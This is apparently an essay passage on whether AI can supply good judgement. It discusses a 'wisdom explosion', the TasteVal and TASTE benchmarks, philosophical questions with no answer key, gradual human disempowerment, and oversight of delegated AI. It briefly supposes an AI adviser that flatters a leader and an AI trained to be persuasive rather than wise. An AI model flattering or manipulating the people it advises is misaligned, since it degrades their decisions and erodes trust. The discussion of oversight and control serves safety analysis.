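In the Heidelberg experiment, mixed groups earned more on average than separate ones, and less intelligent players did better in them. But more intelligent players did worse than they would have among themselves, and they were slower to forgive a partner who had let them down. Given the choice, they would have had a reason to keep apart, although their gain would have been smaller than the other players' loss.

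The Heidelberg players did not know one another's scores, and cooperation might be worse if people knew who was enhanced. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that revealing players' intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because more intelligent players had less trust in less intelligent partners. In one version of another game, where players had to agree on one of two outcomes, the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred.

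Inequality between countries could make AI more dangerous. Benson-Tilsen warns that if one government enhanced its citizens and kept the method secret, a rival might hurry to build powerful AI to avoid falling behind. The rival could begin before the enhanced children grew up.

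## Whether judgement can be handed to AI

Enhanced children would take decades to grow up, but AI models already give advice on anything from a contract to a treaty. If people can't decide fast enough, they could rely on that advice or let the models make some of the decisions. This would help only if the models had good judgement, or if people could tell when they didn't.

### The hope for a wisdom explosion

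In 2024 AI Impacts held an essay competition on how to automate wisdom and philosophy. In a prize-winning entry, *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, Chris Leong suggests that AI companies may be making a grave mistake by aiming for an intelligence explosion, and that perhaps they should aim for a "wisdom explosion", in which each gain in wisdom makes the next one easier. Wiser people are better at telling good advice from bad and at noticing which of their assumptions need questioning, so they learn more from their advisers. Leong doesn't think this has to happen inside a single AI system, and prefers a group of organisations in which people and AI improve together.

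Leong expects a wisdom explosion to be safer than a race for intelligence. A company that rushes to build more capable AI gains money and influence while a careful one is still working out what to do. Reckless people are less likely to want wise AI, and would take longer to build it because their own judgement would be part of the system. If they succeeded, they might see their mistake. A wisdom explosion might also be possible with less powerful models, since the wisest people aren't always the cleverest.

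The process seems hard to start in the places that need it most. People choose their advisers using the judgement they already have, so a leader with poor judgement may choose an AI that flatters him, and its advice could make his judgement worse. Leong accepts that a group would need some wisdom to begin with, but thinks it might be enough that the group isn't too ideological to change course. If reckless companies don't want wise AI, it can restrain them only if someone else uses it to persuade them, as Leong hopes will happen.

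Leong also concedes that intelligence is much easier to train than wisdom. Developers can give a model problems with known solutions, or let it practise in a simulator, but few questions of wisdom have either.

### Help with reasoning, forecasting and agreement

MacAskill and Moorhouse propose a more modest plan in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They recommend building and testing AI tools that help people reason and make deals and decisions, early enough that the tools are widely used before an intelligence explosion is far advanced. They would also remove rules that make it needlessly hard for governments to use these tools.

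Some evidence suggests that AI can help people agree. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator on small groups of British people who disagreed about political questions. Participants preferred its summaries of their common ground to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. But a statement that everyone can accept may still support a bad policy.

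AI is also getting better at some kinds of forecasting. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 AI experiments, given a description of each and the results of earlier ones. They compared the models with a simple rule that guesses the next score will equal the last. The best models eliminated about half of the rule's avoidable error, and on the current trend future models would eliminate 90 per cent by October 2030. Researchers can check such forecasts soon afterwards and learn from the results, which they cannot do with a forecast of how a law will affect a country over twenty years.

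### Two tests of judgement

AI researchers use the word "taste" for judgement about which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. The results of two 2026 tests of taste seem to contradict each other.

In the main part of their study, Jaffe and Sherburn gave models eight AI research problems, such as choosing data to train a language model. Each model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate AI wrote the code so that programming skill would not determine the outcome. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same coding AI and the same limit of 40 hours on one chip. Compared with the best expert attempt on each problem, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that rate, it would need about 17 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40. It also cost about a thirtieth as much.

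The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled only every 14.6 months. The models also lacked some good scientific habits. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored any improvement smaller than that, but Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. When Jaffe and Sherburn had 540 of the models' solutions classified, none contained a component new to the literature, and neither did any of the experts' solutions.

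The other test, from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), has models choose between proposals for AI safety research. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher confidently scored one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time. With so few pairs, guessing would usually score between 40 and 60 per cent, so even Fable 5 was barely better than chance. The other leading models tested did no better than guessing might.

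The comparison favours the researchers. They agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time before discussing the proposals, and the test leaves out the cases they were unsure about. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its authors accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals.

Fable 5 matched the experts 69 per cent of the time when the two proposals responded to different questions. Its overall score implies that it did so only about a quarter of the time in the 18 pairs where both responded to the same question. Judges were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but Baig and colleagues found that models gave the question too much weight in those pairs. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a similar weakness in everyday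 use. Mowshowitz finds that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted, and he rates its intelligence very high and its wisdom very low.

### Why the results differ

The two tests measure different abilities under different conditions:

| | TasteVal | TASTE |
|---|---|---|
| What the model chooses | The next experiment | The better research proposal |
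| What counts as success | A measured score | Agreement with experienced researchers |
| Feedback along the way | A score for each solution it tries | None |
| Best model's result | 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts | 60%, against an estimated 77% for researchers |

*TastyBench*, an earlier attempt to measure research judgement, distinguishes between choosing a research problem and choosing how to approach it. In TasteVal, the problem has already been chosen, and a model that starts with a poor idea gets a low score and can try another. In TASTE, the model judges proposals that nobody has carried out, so it has no results to learn from.

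Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much the feedback matters by hiding the scoring method in four of their tasks. The efficiency of two models fell to 49 and 40 per cent of what it had been. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance. The experts never tried this version, so their efficiency might have fallen as much.

TASTE scores models against expert opinion, so a model with better judgement than the experts would lose marks too. That probably doesn't explain the low scores, because some models changed their stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order. This is a sign of poor judgement whatever the right answer was.

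If AI is better at work that can be scored, it may speed up dangerous research more than the research that would make it safe. Much of the work of making AI more capable has measurable results. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, the blogger frmsaul (2026) points out that people can give such tasks even to an AI they don't trust, because anyone can check the result. Some safety research also has measurable results, such as making models harder to "jailbreak", or trick into breaking their rules. But frmsaul says that people still have to decide which scores are worth improving, and that it is hard to measure whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that AI research agents could multiply flawed methods if they have no reliable way to reject unsound proposals.

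### Questions without an answer key

Many of the decisions people would most like help with depend partly on philosophical questions, such as how much to sacrifice for future generations or whether an AI system can suffer. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety for many years, argues that nobody knows how to check answers to such questions. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), he considers the idea that philosophy is an endless debate, in which a new argument may always overturn the current answer. Unlike mathematicians, who can have a computer check a proof, philosophers have no agreed account of what makes an argument correct. Developers therefore don't know how to train an AI to produce correct philosophical arguments, or how to tell whether it has.

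If developers reward an AI for arguments that people find convincing, they might make it persuasive rather than wise. Researchers could test for this by asking the AI to argue for several incompatible views and showing each argument to a different group of readers. If every group were convinced, the AI's persuasiveness would not be evidence that it was right.

One reply to Dai's objection is that people have improved their moral views without an agreed method, for example when they came to reject slavery. An AI could help with this in ways that people can check, such as finding contradictions, pointing out unstated assumptions or showing that a factual claim is false. The objection is stronger when an AI offers a final answer that people could not revise later.

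### Decisions that cannot wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some problems will arrive before superintelligence does. They are replying to people who expect superintelligence to solve humanity's other problems if researchers make it safe. An AI too weak to give trustworthy advice about world politics might still be able to help somebody design a new weapon.

Other problems may become harder to solve while people wait. The European Union's AI Act took 64 months from proposal to enforcement. A superintelligent adviser could draft a better law in a minute, but if parliaments and regulators kept to their usual schedules, the process would still take most of that time. Countries might agree to share the benefits of AI while none of them knows which will be ahead, but the country that came out ahead would have much less reason to agree afterwards. Early decisions about who owns resources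 in space, or what rights AI systems have, could set precedents that are hard to undo.

People who decide early also know less, which is a reason to start with measures that keep options open. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse propose spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, so that no single group can easily take control. A detailed constitution for space settlements could wait longer, although they want work on the legal framework to begin now.

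### Losing influence step by step

People could lose control even if the AI systems they relied on made no obvious mistakes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments now serve people fairly well because people vote and choose what to buy, and also because companies and governments need them as workers, customers and taxpayers. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy. If AI did most of the work, people would have less to spend, less bargaining power and less influence over companies and governments.

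A manufacturer might let AI choose its suppliers, then its staff, then its investments. Each change would raise profits, and competitors that insisted on human approval would lose business. Young people would stop training for jobs they expected AI to take. Ten years later the company could in theory return the decisions to people, but hardly anyone would know how to make them, even though no step had looked wrong at the time.

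Kulveit and colleagues think that losses in one area would lead to losses in others. Companies that had grown rich by replacing people could use their money to influence politics. A government that relied on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, who might then find it harder to protect their economic position by voting.

Countries that depend on oil offer a rough comparison. Many governments with large oil revenues need little from taxpayers and give them little say. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, and pensioners in many countries have considerable political influence even though they no longer work. Strong institutions can therefore protect people whose labour a government doesn't need, especially if the institutions existed first. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that even oil states need people as soldiers, police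 and officials, so no government has yet been able to do without them. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Advice, delegation and permanent transfer

Much depends on whether people only take an AI's advice, let it act but keep the power to take decisions back, or give up that power permanently.

Someone who takes advice still makes the decision, so they need enough time and knowledge to disagree. A minister could write down a provisional choice before reading the AI's recommendation, then ask a different model for the best case against that recommendation. Two models trained on similar data may make the same mistake, so the minister would also need some human experts. These checks are slow, and if each decision takes an hour of the minister's attention, the minister can make only about ten a day, however many excellent recommendations the AI makes.

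Delegation removes that limit, because the AI can act without waiting. The people responsible then have to notice when it goes wrong, be able to stop it, have another way of getting the work done, and limit the damage it can do before they notice. For example, if a bank's AI approves 100 loans an hour, day and night, and staff check it once every 30 days, a fault could affect 72,000 loans between checks. Daily checks would reduce this to 2,400. That many errors might be acceptable for small loans, but even one mistaken missile launch would not be.

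People can also gradually lose the power to take decisions back from AI. Jack Clark predicts in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that people will hand over more and more of core AI research as the systems improve. If the researchers who remain no longer understand the newest models, they will find it hard to resume the work. Regular practice without AI would help, as would expiry dates on AI's authority. If an AI's authority to set interest rates lapsed every year unless parliament renewed it, people would regain control by default. But if countries that kept AI in charge did better economically, parliament might renew it routinely, unless those countries had agreed on common limits.

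After a permanent transfer, nobody could correct a mistake, so people would have to get the AI's aims and reasoning right beforehand. For an AI with broad powers, that would require a way to check philosophical answers, which Dai says we lack. The decision would also bind people who had no say in it, including everyone not yet born. A narrow transfer would demand less. Two hostile countries might let an AI enforce a ban on some weapon because neither could switch it off. They would have to agree on what the ban covered and make sure the system could do nothing else, and they could not fix a badly worded rule later.
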